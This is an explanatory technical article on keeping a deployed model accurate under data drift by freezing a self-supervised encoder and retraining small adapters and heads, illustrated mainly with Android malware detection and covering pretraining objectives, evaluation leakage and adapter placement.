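# Maintaining a model under data drift with a frozen self-supervised encoder and small trainable adapters

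## What is frozen, what is trained and how data drift

Data drift is change over time in the data that a deployed machine-learning model receives, and it lowers the model's accuracy even if the model stays the same. Malware detection is a well-measured example. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested it unchanged on later ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware it flags with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 97.5 out of 100 on held-out months of 2013 and 2014, 59.5 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

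Whenever accuracy drops, a team can retrain the whole model on old and new data. This takes computing time, requires keeping all the old data, and produces a new model that someone must check from scratch. A less demanding option is to train the large part of the model once, without labels, then freeze it and retrain only a small adapter and the output layer as new data arrive. Whether this works well enough depends on how drift affects the frozen part.

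The detector in *LAMDA* erred almost entirely by missing malware. It missed 1.7% at first, 50.5% in 2016–17 and 64.1% after that, while its false alarms on harmless apps stayed below 3%. The size of the decline varies with the data. On an older collection of Android apps, the same type of detector scored 86.0 one year after its training data, 66.8 a year later, and then held at 68.2. Scores can also partly recover, as they did in *LAMDA* for apps from 2019 to 2022 before dropping again. In *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), training on 2013 apps alone gave an F1 of 91.6 on 2014 apps, 40.3 on 2016–17 and 35.7 on 2018–25. *Moirae* (2026) reports accuracy of 92.5% in 2017 and 61.5% in 2021 for a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, though that detector is the baseline for a competing method.

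### The parts of the model

The frozen-encoder design splits a model into three parts and writes a prediction as

prediction = H(A(E(x)))

where x is the input in numerical form. For an Android app, x might be a long list of ones and zeros, one for each permission, function call or web address that an app may contain.

The encoder E, the large part of the model, turns an input x into a much shorter vector of numbers, z = E(x), called its representation, embedding or latent vector. The adapter A is a small trainable module that corrects z. The head H is a small final layer, often a single linear one, that turns the corrected vector into a prediction, such as the probability that an app is malicious. *Concept Drift Adaptation Using Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning In Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Kharma et al., 2026) uses this notation for a detector in which only A and H change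 after deployment.

The encoder gets its weights from self-supervised pretraining, in which it learns to predict parts or properties of unlabelled data. A common method hides some entries of x and trains the encoder, with a temporary second network attached, to fill them in. Because no analyst has to decide which apps are malicious, the training set can be far larger than a labelled one. The pretraining data are collected before deployment, during the initialisation period. Later data arrive in windows of, for example, a month or a year, and the team may update the model after each window.

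The encoder never changes, so the same app yields the same z in every window, and a team can compare representations across years. The team can also store the representations of old inputs and train on them again without rerunning the encoder.

A typical adapter has the form

A(z) = z + W_up · ReLU(W_down · z)

The matrix W_down maps the d numbers of z to m numbers, where m is smaller than d. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, W_up maps the result back to d numbers, and the adapter adds these to z. If W_up starts near zero, A(z) is almost equal to z, so the first update starts from the existing model's behaviour. Including the constant terms, the adapter has 2md + d + m parameters.

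Kamol and colleagues kept 2,390 features from each app's code and manifest. An encoder that passes that many features through layers of 256, 128 and 128 units has about 661,500 parameters. An adapter on its output with m = 16 has 4,240, or 0.6% as many, and a linear head for a yes-or-no prediction has 129. Training an encoder of that size from scratch takes little compute, so freezing it saves little, whereas freezing an encoder with hundreds of millions of weights saves much more. For small models, the case for freezing has to rest on stability and on how few labels an update needs.

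### The kinds of shift

Drift is one kind of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. The joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its label y can be factored as p(y | x) p(x) or as p(x | y) p(y), and the standard kinds of shift are defined by which factor changes. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) gives the formal conditions, and *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with malware.

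- In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same: after a platform update, apps of every sort call some Android functions more often and others less.
- In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x | y) stays the same: malware goes from one app in ten to one in five, but malicious and harmless apps each look as they did before.
- In concept shift, p(y | x) changes: a new malware family has the same recorded features as ordinary apps, so a feature list that used to indicate a harmless app no longer does.

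Label shift alone can make a detector look much worse. A detector that flags 90% of malware and wrongly flags 3% of harmless apps has an F1 of about 93 if 40% of apps are malicious. If 1.4% are malicious, the same error rates give an F1 of about 45, because false alarms now outnumber true ones. These are the actual malware shares for 2013 and 2024 in the data of Kamol and colleagues, where 2024 has 760 malicious apps and 54,869 harmless ones. The drop probably reflects what the app archive offered in each year more than the true rate of malware on phones, but it still affects the F1 scores.

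Label shift alone cannot explain the *LAMDA* result, however. Under pure label shift p(x | y) is constant, so a fixed detector keeps missing the same share of malware. In *LAMDA* that share rose from 1.7% to 64.1%, which means the malware itself had changed. Malware can change within a few years. In *McNdroid*, the family dowgin fell from 11,824 samples in 2014 to 32 in 2017, while dnotua rose from 5 to 3,547.

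Researchers disagree about which kind of shift this is. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) holds that the sources of drift in malware affect only the distribution of inputs, which makes all of it covariate shift. *ADAPT* (2025) treats the evolving behaviour of malware as "real" concept drift, a change in the relation between features and labels, as opposed to "virtual" drift. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as x. If x is the complete program, its label seldom changes, and new malware mostly adds new inputs. If x is a list of permissions and function calls, a harmless app and a malicious one can share the same list, and p(y | x) changes whenever the proportion of malicious apps with that list changes. Barbero and colleagues add that it can be extremely hard to say how much error each type of shift causes, which is why security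 researchers commonly call all three types "concept drift".

A frozen encoder can also turn covariate shift in the inputs into concept shift in the representation. The adapter and head receive only the encoder's output z, not the input x, so they can learn only p(y | z). Suppose the encoder maps a harmless torch app and a trojan disguised as one to the same z, and that 90 of every 100 apps at that point are harmless this year but only 50 next year. The probability of malware given z rises from 10% to 50%, although no app's label has changed. Retraining the head will move its estimate to 50%, which is correct on average, but no head or adapter placed after the encoder can distinguish the two apps.

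### Five maintenance choices

At the end of each window the team can leave the model alone or retrain some or all of it.

| Choice | What training changes | Data the update needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | None, though checking accuracy still takes some labels |
| Retrain the head | H | Labelled data from the new window |
| Retrain adapter and head | A and H | Labelled data from the new window, usually more than for the head alone |
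| Full fine-tuning | E, A and H, starting from the existing weights | Labelled data from the new window, often with some old data to limit forgetting |
| Full retraining | The whole model, from a fresh start | Old and new labelled data together |

How far down the table a team needs to go depends partly on the kind of shift. For pure label shift, Lemberger and Panico show that it is enough to multiply the model's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. In a two-class model with a logistic head, this changes only one constant in H. Covariate shift leaves the correct answer for each input unchanged, but it moves the data into regions where the model had few training examples and may answer poorly. Concept shift requires new labels because some of the old ones are now wrong. *Environment and Distribution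 Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, says that after an abrupt change of concept one can hardly do better than collect new labels and train from scratch. When the task changes slowly, which the textbook considers the usual case, it recommends updating the existing weights with a few training steps on new data.

Regular updating helps considerably. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that selects up to 400 apps a month for labelling and then retrains. It used the same kind of features as their fixed detector and reached an F1 of 87.0 on 2016–17 and 70.5 on 2018–25, while the fixed detector reached 40.3 and 35.7. The two are different models, so the gap is not due to updating alone. The updated model also still lost 25 points between its first test year and the last period.

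Some updates need no labels. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that adjust a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, using its own predictions as a guide. The persistent risks it identifies are that the model forgets what it learned before deployment and that early mistakes feed into later updates. A team can also continue the encoder's self-supervised pretraining on newer unlabelled data, but then the encoder is no longer frozen, and the adapter and head need retraining to match it.

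### Where the parts come from

Machine learning researchers have long kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a small component on top of it. The simplest version, the linear probe, trains only a linear head on the network's representations. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, call the general approach feature-based transfer and note that fine-tuning the whole network often performs better. Adapters came from the search for a method between these two.

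Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017), in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, put small adapter modules inside an image network so that one network could handle very different kinds of images, from dog breeds to stop signs and digits. Houlsby and colleagues applied adapters to language models, which the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024) credits as the first use of adapters for transfer learning in language processing. They inserted modules of the squeeze-and-expand form given above into every layer of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. For each task, they trained the adapters, a new head and the small normalisation layers, and froze the rest of BERT.

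On GLUE, a set of English-language tests, the model with adapters averaged 80.0 and the fully fine-tuned model 80.4, though adapter training updated only 3.6% as many parameters. On 17 further text-classification tasks, the averages were 73.3 and 73.7. The gap was larger on some individual tasks, with adapters 5 points ahead on one and 4 points behind on another, the detection of spam text messages. Fine-tuning only the top layers of BERT averaged 74.0 across the 17 tasks, slightly better than either, but its best setting still trained about half the network.

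*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces the inserted module with a correction to the weights themselves. Each chosen weight matrix W stays frozen, and the model computes with W + UV, where U and V are thin trained matrices. Their product has the same shape as W, but together they contain far fewer numbers. One of the two starts at zero, so training again begins from the original model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the correction takes up 35 megabytes, while a full fine-tuned copy takes 350 gigabytes. On GLUE, RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained parameters and 86.4 when all 125 million were fine-tuned.

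*Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for adapter methods, describes them all as training a small set of parameters Φ to minimise the loss while the model's pretrained parameters Θ stay fixed. LoRA is therefore an adapter in this broad sense, although it adds no separate layer.

All these experiments adapted a model to new tasks, not to later data. Houlsby and colleagues could claim perfect memory of earlier tasks because each task had its own adapter and the shared weights stayed fixed. A detector under drift performs one task throughout. If the team retrains the same adapter in every window, the new values overwrite the old ones, and the adapter can lose what it learned from earlier windows.

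The case for a frozen encoder rests on the claims that its representation z still contains the information later predictions need as data drift, and that small updates to the adapter and head recover most of the performance that full retraining would. Sabbah and colleagues make both claims for Android malware, but they don't compare their approach with a fully retrained model.

The claims about the usefulness of the representation and the value of small updates need separate tests. To test the first, a team can train a new head on plenty of new labels over the unchanged encoder (a refitted head) and check whether its accuracy falls from window to window. To test the second, the team has to compare the model that received small updates with a fully retrained model that had the same new labels, scoring both on the same later data. The GLUE results support the second claim only by analogy, because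 the text in those tests was no newer than what BERT and RoBERTa could already handle, whereas under drift the encoder's inputs move away from its pretraining data.

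## Pretraining the encoder before deployment

Pretraining determines what information the encoder keeps from its input, and therefore what the adapter and head can use later. Sabbah and colleagues divided their Android data into yearly windows from 2008 to 2020.

1. Choose the initialisation period. They took the first three windows, 2008 to 2010, and began deployment with 2011.
2. Fit the feature scaling on that period alone. For each feature, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and replace each value x with (x − μ)/σ. Reuse the same μ and σ in every later window. If they changed each year, the same app would reach the encoder as a different input and get a different z.
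3. Pretrain the encoder on the scaled data with the temporary second network, the decoder, attached. It turns z back into a full-length input and here has the encoder's layers in reverse order.
4. Discard the decoder, which served only to compute the training loss.
5. Freeze the encoder, then train the adapter and head on labelled data. Sabbah and colleagues used the last initialisation window for this and made four passes through the training sample.

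### What each objective keeps and discards

Masked reconstruction scores the network on how well it fills in hidden entries. Let x be the scaled input, x̂ the decoder's output, and m a random list of ones and zeros in which m_j = 1 means that feature j is hidden. Sabbah and colleagues set the hidden entries to zero and minimise

L = Σ m_j (x_j − x̂_j)² / (Σ m_j + ε)

where both sums run over all features and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

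Suppose the scaled input is (1.2, −0.5, 0.3, 2.0, −0.8) and the program hides the second and fourth entries by setting them to zero. The encoder then receives (1.2, 0, 0.3, 0, −0.8). If the decoder returns −0.1 and 1.4 for the hidden entries, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The loss is their average, 0.26, and ignores the decoder's output for the other three entries. A network that had learned nothing could guess zero, the mean of every scaled feature, for both hidden entries, and its loss would be about 2.1.

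The network can beat that guess only by using relations between features. For example, an app that asks for permission to send text messages usually contains the function call that sends them. Masked reconstruction therefore preserves features that help predict other features. Encoding a feature unrelated to all the others does not lower the loss, so the encoder may drop it even if it is the one that marks an app as malicious.

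Results on images suggest some caution about using masked reconstruction to pretrain an encoder that will stay frozen. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) describes networks trained to fill in hidden pixels as strong starting points for fine-tuning, but adds that predicting a learned representation of the hidden region gives more powerful, higher-level features. *RootQuantV2* (Parth et al., 2026) cites a comparison of frozen encoders on estimating depth from a single image, in which DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, beat a masked autoencoder. The ranking may differ for app features, but a team that plans to freeze its encoder should still compare pretraining objectives with the encoder frozen, because fine-tuning can hide differences between them.

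Contrastive learning trains the encoder to match two altered copies of the same input. The program might crop a photograph in two ways, or drop two different random sets of features from an app. For each input i in a batch, the loss is

L_i = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s(i, k) is the cosine similarity between the representation of i's first copy and that of k's second copy. The sum runs over all inputs k in the batch, and the constant τ controls how strongly the loss punishes near misses. Take a batch of three inputs with τ = 0.5. If the first input has a similarity of 0.8 with its own second copy and of 0.2 and −0.1 with the others, its loss is 0.38. If all three similarities were equal, it would be 1.10.

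The encoder lowers this loss by keeping what the two copies share and what distinguishes one input from another, and by discarding whatever the alterations change. Choosing the alterations therefore requires predicting which features will matter later. If the program often drops the text-message permission, the encoder learns to give nearly the same z with or without it, which is bad for a malware detector.

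DINOv3 comes from the same line of methods, but it trains a student network to match a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image instead of comparing the image with other inputs. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Siméoni and colleagues add a loss for predicting the representations of hidden image patches and a term that spreads the representations of different images apart.

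Next-event prediction suits data that come as sequences, such as words, system calls or the entries in a patient's record. The model reads the events in order and assigns a probability to each possible next one. For a sequence of n events the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(e_t | e_1, …, e_{t−1})

An event that the model predicted with 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum, and one predicted with 10% probability adds 2.30. This objective keeps information from the past that helps predict the near future and discards details that don't. Frequent routine events make up most of the sum, so z may contain little information about a rare event, even one that matters greatly for the final task.

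He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained two text models of similar size on the same seven billion tokens (word pieces) published before 2000. ChronoBERT learned to predict masked words and ChronoGPT to predict the next word. After fine-tuning, ChronoBERT scored 84.7 on the GLUE language tests and ChronoGPT scored 75.4. They attribute the gap to ChronoBERT using the words on both sides, while ChronoGPT reads only from left to right. But ChronoBERT also trained on 460 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with 21 billion for ChronoGPT, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

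### Pretraining with and without labels

A team with enough labels could pretrain the encoder to predict them directly, but a supervised encoder only needs to keep information that predicts the current labels. Suppose nearly all malware in the initialisation period sends premium-rate text messages. A supervised encoder can reach a low loss by keeping that signal and dropping the rest, including how an app loads additional code. If later malware downloads its harmful part after installation, z may not contain the evidence needed to detect it, however many new labels the head is trained on. Masked reconstruction keeps the code-loading features as long as they help predict other features.

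However, a representation has limited capacity, and without labels the encoder may fill it with common, predictable features such as advertising libraries, which help little in detecting malware.

Mataraso, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on hospital records in *Benchmarking of pre-training strategies for electronic health record foundation models*. They pretrained on 405,679 Stanford patients who had prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs, then fine-tuned on 5,525 patients who had received doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart. In pretraining, one model learned to fill in hidden entries of the patient's record, and another learned to predict major cardiac events within 12 months. A baseline had no pretraining. The table gives the AUROC on the doxorubicin patients, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the event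 above a random patient who did not.

| Pretraining | Cardiac events within 12 months | Death within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Supervised, on cardiac events | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Self-supervised, on hidden entries | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Supervised pretraining performed clearly best when the pretraining task matched the later task. When the later task was instead predicting death, supervised pretraining did slightly worse than no pretraining, and the self-supervised model performed best by a small margin.

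This is only indirect evidence about drift, because Mataraso and colleagues tested the model on a different task rather than a different year, and split patients at random. They also fine-tuned some of the pretrained layers, choosing how many to freeze by what worked best. This fine-tuning seems to have mattered for the self-supervised model, since none of the 50 record entries that received the most attention were the same before and after it, compared with 48 of 50 in the supervised model. Attention is a rough guide to what a model uses, but it remains unclear how well the self-supervised model would have done with every layer frozen.

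Malware detection under drift falls between the two hospital tasks. The task of deciding whether an app is malicious stays the same every year, which favours supervised pretraining, but the features that distinguish malicious apps change, which favours self-supervised pretraining. A team with many early labels has good reason to try both, by pretraining each encoder on the first part of the initialisation period, freezing it, and comparing heads trained on the last part. With few labels the comparison has little value, since the supervised hospital model relied on 41,653 recorded cardiac events.

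### Training an encoder or borrowing one

Sabbah and colleagues trained their encoder on their own early data. For images, text and some time series, a team can instead download an encoder pretrained on far more data. A pretrained encoder is seldom available for a list of app features that one research group has selected.

DINOv3, from Meta, is a prominent image encoder designed to be used frozen. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion public Instagram images and selected 1.689 billion that cover visual concepts evenly. They added images similar to those in chosen research datasets, along with several complete public datasets. In a shorter trial run, a model trained on the unselected pool reached 70.1% accuracy at identifying species in the iNaturalist dataset, while one trained on the final mixture reached 87.0%. Breadth and balance evidently matter a great deal, and few teams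 could match either with their own images.

The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, and Meta used it to train smaller ones. *UltraBench 2* (2026), an evaluation on ultrasound images, lists versions with 86 million and 307 million parameters. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes a later encoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of DINOv3 and two other large encoders.

A borrowed encoder's performance when frozen depends on the task. With its encoder frozen, DINOv3 scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard object-detection test, and beat specialised models that had been fine-tuned. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that earlier encoders, including DINOv2, often do poorly at object detection when frozen. In agricultural imaging, Parth et al. report modest but consistent gains over the older practice of starting from a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, with the largest gains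 where labels are few.

Training your own large encoder is expensive but possible. *HERO* (2026) describes a tissue-image encoder trained with the DINO recipe in about ten days on 32 A100 GPUs, or some 7,700 GPU-hours. ChronoBERT, a text encoder, performed well with limited early data. Its 1999 version, with 149 million parameters, slightly outscored BERT on GLUE (84.7 against 84.5), and yearly updates through 2024, on 65 billion more tokens, added less than a point. Models trained on narrower collections did worse, with one trained on financial documents scoring 76.4 and one trained on news up to 1963 scoring 79.4. He and colleagues attribute these lower scores to both the quantity and the variety of text. All these scores come from fine-tuned models, so they don't establish how well the models work when frozen.

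A borrowed encoder also needs more computation for every prediction, because each new input has to pass through it. The small app encoder has about 661,500 parameters and needs roughly that many multiplications per app. The 307-million-parameter DINOv3 model needs about 80 billion for a 256-by-256-pixel image, because it applies nearly all its weights to each of the image's 256 patches. The largest DINOv3 model needs about 1.7 trillion. Larger encoders can be more accurate, though. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) used frozen features to identify the stages of an operation on video, and accuracy increased from the 86-million-parameter version of DINOv3 to the largest. The two bigger versions beat I3D, an established supervised video network, in all five rounds of testing, while the smallest roughly tied with it.

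Another drawback of borrowing an encoder is that the period covered by its training data is often unknown. Siméoni and colleagues describe in detail how they chose the Instagram images but give no dates for them. An encoder trained to imitate several others, such as C-RADIOv4, can pick up information from any period covered by those encoders' training data.

### Leakage from later data

Before relying on a frozen encoder, a team will usually simulate deployment by pretraining on data from early years and testing on data from later ones. The simulation is valid only if nothing from the later years affects the model. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) requires all training data to predate all test data and the tests to contain a realistic share of malware. Results reported without such precautions can be far too high. In that study, correcting the bias lowered the measured performance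 of well-known Android detectors by up to 50%.

Scaling can easily leak future information into pretraining. If μ and σ come from all years together, the early model's inputs already reflect how common each feature will become. Feature selection can leak more. Android apps yield more than two million features of the kind Kan and colleagues used, of which they kept the 10,000 that a trained classifier weighted most heavily. If a team makes such a selection with labelled apps from every year, its early encoder's feature list will include function calls that only later malware uses, which nobody could have known to select at the time. Sabbah and colleagues fit their scaling on the initialisation period alone, but they don't say which years they used to select features.

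A different problem arises if the initialisation period is too short to include any app with a certain feature. That feature's μ and scaled values are then all zero, so the weights that connect it to the encoder get no training signal and stay close to their random starting values. When apps with the feature arrive in a later window, those weights add noise to z. Sabbah and colleagues report results only for a three-year period, so it is unclear from their experiments whether three years is enough. A team can check by pretraining one encoder on two years of data and another on three, then testing both on the same later window. It can also count how many of that window's features never varied during initialisation.

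Leakage is hardest to detect when a borrowed encoder was trained on data from the test years. The frozen representation then looks more durable than it is, because the encoder has already learned from the simulation's "future" data, which it can't do in deployment. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included the test series, from indirect leakage, where it included related series from the same dates. They traced 401 datasets through 22 published forecasting models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them.

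To measure indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues trained a small model on 484 series and withheld the S&P 500. When the training data for seven other stock indices ran through the 2020 market crash instead of stopping in December 2019, the average error on the S&P 500 during the crash fell from 217 to 190. The advantage disappeared after the beginning of May. They also describe an experiment on Madrid's public transport, in which letting bus, road and train data run into the test period cut the error on withheld metro data by 43%. This is probably close to a worst case, because nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro.

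Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found much less direct leakage in Chronos, a released forecasting model. They compared rain gauges whose records were in its training files with nearby gauges whose records were not, over the same years. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, they put the benefit of having trained on a gauge's own record below about 5 to 6% of the model's loss. When they added copies of test series to further training, most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before the benefit became detectable, and Chronos had probably been trained on each day of the gauge records only about once. The 5 to 6% limit does not cover indirect leakage, because both groups of gauges recorded the same storms.

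Evidence from financial news is mixed on whether pretraining on text from the test period inflates forecasting results. He and colleagues used frozen text encoders and a small regression head to forecast stock returns from headlines. A portfolio based on ChronoBERT, using only versions trained on text from before each test year, had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 4.80. One based on Llama 3.1, whose training text ran past the whole test period, had a ratio of 4.90. The researchers concluded that the bias was modest, but Llama 3.1 is also more than fifty times larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training dates from that of model size. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and reports a statistically significant gain of 0.26 percentage points of return per standard deviation for models whose training data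 include the outcome period.

An overall score can also hide leakage from pretraining data. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) splits each return forecast into a background part, which reflects a firm's news over the previous year, and a part that reflects the current news. With Llama-2, whose training data end in September 2022, the correlation between the background part and actual returns fell from 1.34% before January 2023 to 0.61% afterwards. With RoBERTa, whose data end in 2019, it rose from 0.68% to 0.85%. The current-news part showed no such relative decline, and a portfolio using the whole Llama-2 representation kept performing well after the cutoff. This pattern is consistent with Llama-2 having memorised how firms later fared. However, its advantage had largely disappeared by 2021, perhaps because its knowledge effectively ends earlier than its stated cutoff.

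A team can check a text encoder for leakage by asking it about dated events. When He and colleagues asked each yearly ChronoBERT to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election, no version named a first-term president elected after its cutoff. If an encoder has no published cutoff, the cautious choice is to treat its release date as the cutoff and test only on data recorded later. For DINOv3, that means images taken after August 2025. This follows the rule of Meyer and colleagues that every test observation must be later than the latest training date of any model in the comparison. A gap between scores before and after the cutoff does not by itself measure leakage, because one period may be easier to predict than the other. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall recorded after the Chronos release was easier to forecast than the older records, by about twice the difference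 they were trying to detect.

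## Choosing where the adapter goes and how large it is

With the encoder frozen, a team can put the trainable module after the encoder, inside it, in front of it, or after the final prediction. The choice affects which kinds of drift the module can repair, how much compute each update takes, and how much access to the model the team needs.

### Four placements

Training uses a gradient, which gives the direction to change each trainable number to reduce the loss. To compute it, the program starts from the error in the prediction and works backwards through the model to the trainable parts.

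When the adapter sits after the encoder, like the squeeze-and-expand bottleneck A(z), the gradient passes only through the head, so the encoder needs no backward pass. The adapter can shift, stretch or bend the representations. For example, if a platform update moves the representations of all apps in one direction, the adapter can move them back so that the old head works again. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) trains only this kind of adapter, with the head fixed, to move a model from the hospital database MIMIC-IV to the older MIMIC-III.

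Modules inside the encoder include LoRA's corrections to the weight matrices and the bottleneck modules that Houlsby and colleagues put into BERT. The gradient passes back through the head and every frozen layer after the first module. These modules can change how later layers combine features, so they can preserve information that those layers would otherwise discard. However, z changes with every update, so the team can compare representations across years only if it also keeps running the original encoder.

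An input adapter a transforms x before it reaches the encoder, so the prediction becomes ŷ = H(E(a(x))). If φ stands for the adapter's parameters, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂ŷ) · (∂ŷ/∂z) · (∂z/∂a) · (∂a/∂φ)

An input adapter suits drift in how instruments record the data, such as a miscalibrated sensor or a new scanner. Training it uses ∂z/∂a, which describes how the representation responds to each input number. Computing this derivative requires backpropagating through the whole encoder, even though the encoder's weights stay frozen.

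An output correction c adjusts the finished prediction of the whole frozen model F:

corrected prediction = F(x) + c(F(x), x)

Training the correction c doesn't require gradients through the model F, so F can be a closed service that returns only predictions. c can remove systematic errors, such as forecasts that are always 5% too low. If c takes only F(x) as input, it must apply the same correction to any two inputs with the same prediction. Giving it x as well removes this limit, but the more c relies on x, the closer it comes to being a second model.

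### What an adapter after the encoder cannot recover

No adapter or head placed after the encoder can tell apart two inputs with the same z, such as the torch app and the disguised trojan. A limit on accuracy follows from this in four steps.

1. Together the adapter and head compute some function g(z), which gives one prediction for each value of z.
2. Among the inputs that share a value of z, the best possible g predicts the most common label. Its overall accuracy is Σ_z p(z) · max_y p(y | z).
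3. Since z depends on x alone, p(y | z) is the average of p(y | x) over the inputs that share z. For any label, that average is at most the average of max_y p(y | x), so max_y p(y | z) is too.
4. Averaged over all z, the quantity max_y p(y | x) is the best accuracy that any model reading x could reach. The best accuracy from z therefore never exceeds it, and falls below it whenever inputs that share a z have no most likely label in common.

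The same argument applies to A(z), which depends only on z, so no adapter after the encoder can raise the limit, however large it is.

The general result is the data-processing inequality, I(y; A(z)) ≤ I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x). The mutual information I(y; z) measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about y. What x and z together reveal about y splits in two ways:

I(y; x) + I(y; z | x) = I(y; z) + I(y; x | z)

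Once x is known, z adds no information about y, so I(y; z | x) is zero. The chain rule then gives I(y; x) = I(y; z) + I(y; x | z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(y; z) is at most I(y; x).

In a toy example, each input has two binary features, u and v, and the four combinations are equally common. The encoder can output only one number and keeps u, so z = u. At first the label equals u, so a simple head is always right.

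Suppose the rule flips, so that the label is now 1 exactly when u is 0. The old head is then always wrong. Replacing it with a head that reverses its answer makes every prediction correct, so freezing the encoder does not reduce accuracy even though the relation between inputs and labels has changed completely.

Now suppose the label comes to depend on v instead. Among inputs with z = 0, half have label 1 and half have label 0, and the same holds for z = 1. Every head is right half the time, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

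An input adapter can avoid this limit because it receives both features and can swap them, putting v in the position that used to hold u. The encoder then outputs z = v, and the original head is always right. Training can find this solution because z depends on the first position, so the gradient reaches the adapter weights that control that position.

Whether an adapter inside the encoder can recover v depends on which layer drops it. If the first layer passes on both features and the second layer has weights (1, 0), LoRA on the second layer can add (−1, 1) to change them to (0, 1). If the first layer drops v, only changing that layer's weights or the input will help.

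Even then, the encoder's output limits how much information gets through. If the label had four values, one for each combination of u and v, a single binary z would allow at most 50% accuracy, wherever the adapter was placed.

If the encoder had kept both features, an adapter after it could still be useful. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when u and v differ. A linear head is right in at most three of the four cases. An adapter with one hidden unit can compute ReLU(u + v − 1), which is 1 only when both features are 1, and subtract twice that value from the first component of z. The two components then sum to the correct label in all four cases. Without the ReLU, the adapter would add nothing to a retrained linear head, because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one.

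Real encoders rarely give two different inputs exactly the same z. More often, the two representations are so close that a head needs very large weights and far more labels than an update provides to separate them.

### Which layers suit which shift

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues tested which part of an image classifier to retrain after different kinds of shift. Without adding adapters, they retrained one block of layers on a small set of labelled images from the new distribution, froze the rest, and compared the result with retraining the whole network.

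| Shift | Best part to retrain | Accuracy after retraining that part | Accuracy after retraining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-C) | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| New subtypes within the same classes (Entity-30) | Middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Each label replaced by another (CIFAR-Flip) | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |

The flipped labels correspond to the toy case where a new head is enough. Lee and colleagues also prove that, in a two-layer network, if an invertible matrix distorts the inputs and the labels stay the same, some setting of the first layer always undoes the distortion, while retraining the last layer may not be enough. If the inputs stay the same and every target is multiplied by a constant, changing the last layer can always fix the error, but changing the first may not.

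A further experiment added noise to one block of a trained network. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 33.7% for retraining the last layer. When the noise was in the last layer, retraining that layer gave 91.8%, compared with 37.4% for retraining the first block.

The shift in the satellite images, which spans both time and region, comes closest to drift in a deployed model. Accuracy was 35.5% with no retraining, 36.9% after retraining the last layer, 38.9% after retraining everything and 44.9% after retraining the last three blocks. Updating only the last layer would have missed most of the available gain.

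The advantage of retraining one block depends on having few labels. On corrupted images, the gap between retraining the first block and retraining the whole network narrowed as labelled data increased. Finding the best block also takes one training run per block. A method from Lee and colleagues needs less computation. It divides the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and trains the layers with high ratios faster. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, and in the noise experiment the ratio was highest in the damaged block. A team can compute the same ratio on new labelled data to see which layers drift affects.

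### Evidence for correcting the input

Some teams can't change a model's weights at all, for example because a regulator approved that exact version. Gotfrid, Aran and colleagues designed InputAdapter for such clinical models in *Adapt the Data, Not the Model* (2026), a poster at ICML workshops. They trained recurrent networks on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV and applied them to two other databases, eICU and HiRID. Without adaptation, the models lost 4.1 to 14.5 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale.

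On eICU, the InputAdapter raised AUROC from 71.6 to 76.3 for sepsis, from 80.8 to 85.6 for death and from 85.6 to 90.8 for acute kidney injury. The best of 15 alternative methods reached 76.2, 84.5 and 89.5 on the same tasks. On HiRID, the adapter recovered 7.5 of the 14.5 points lost for kidney injury but still beat a model trained on HiRID itself by 1.7 points, so part of the loss was probably due to harder cases in the new hospital, which no update could fix.

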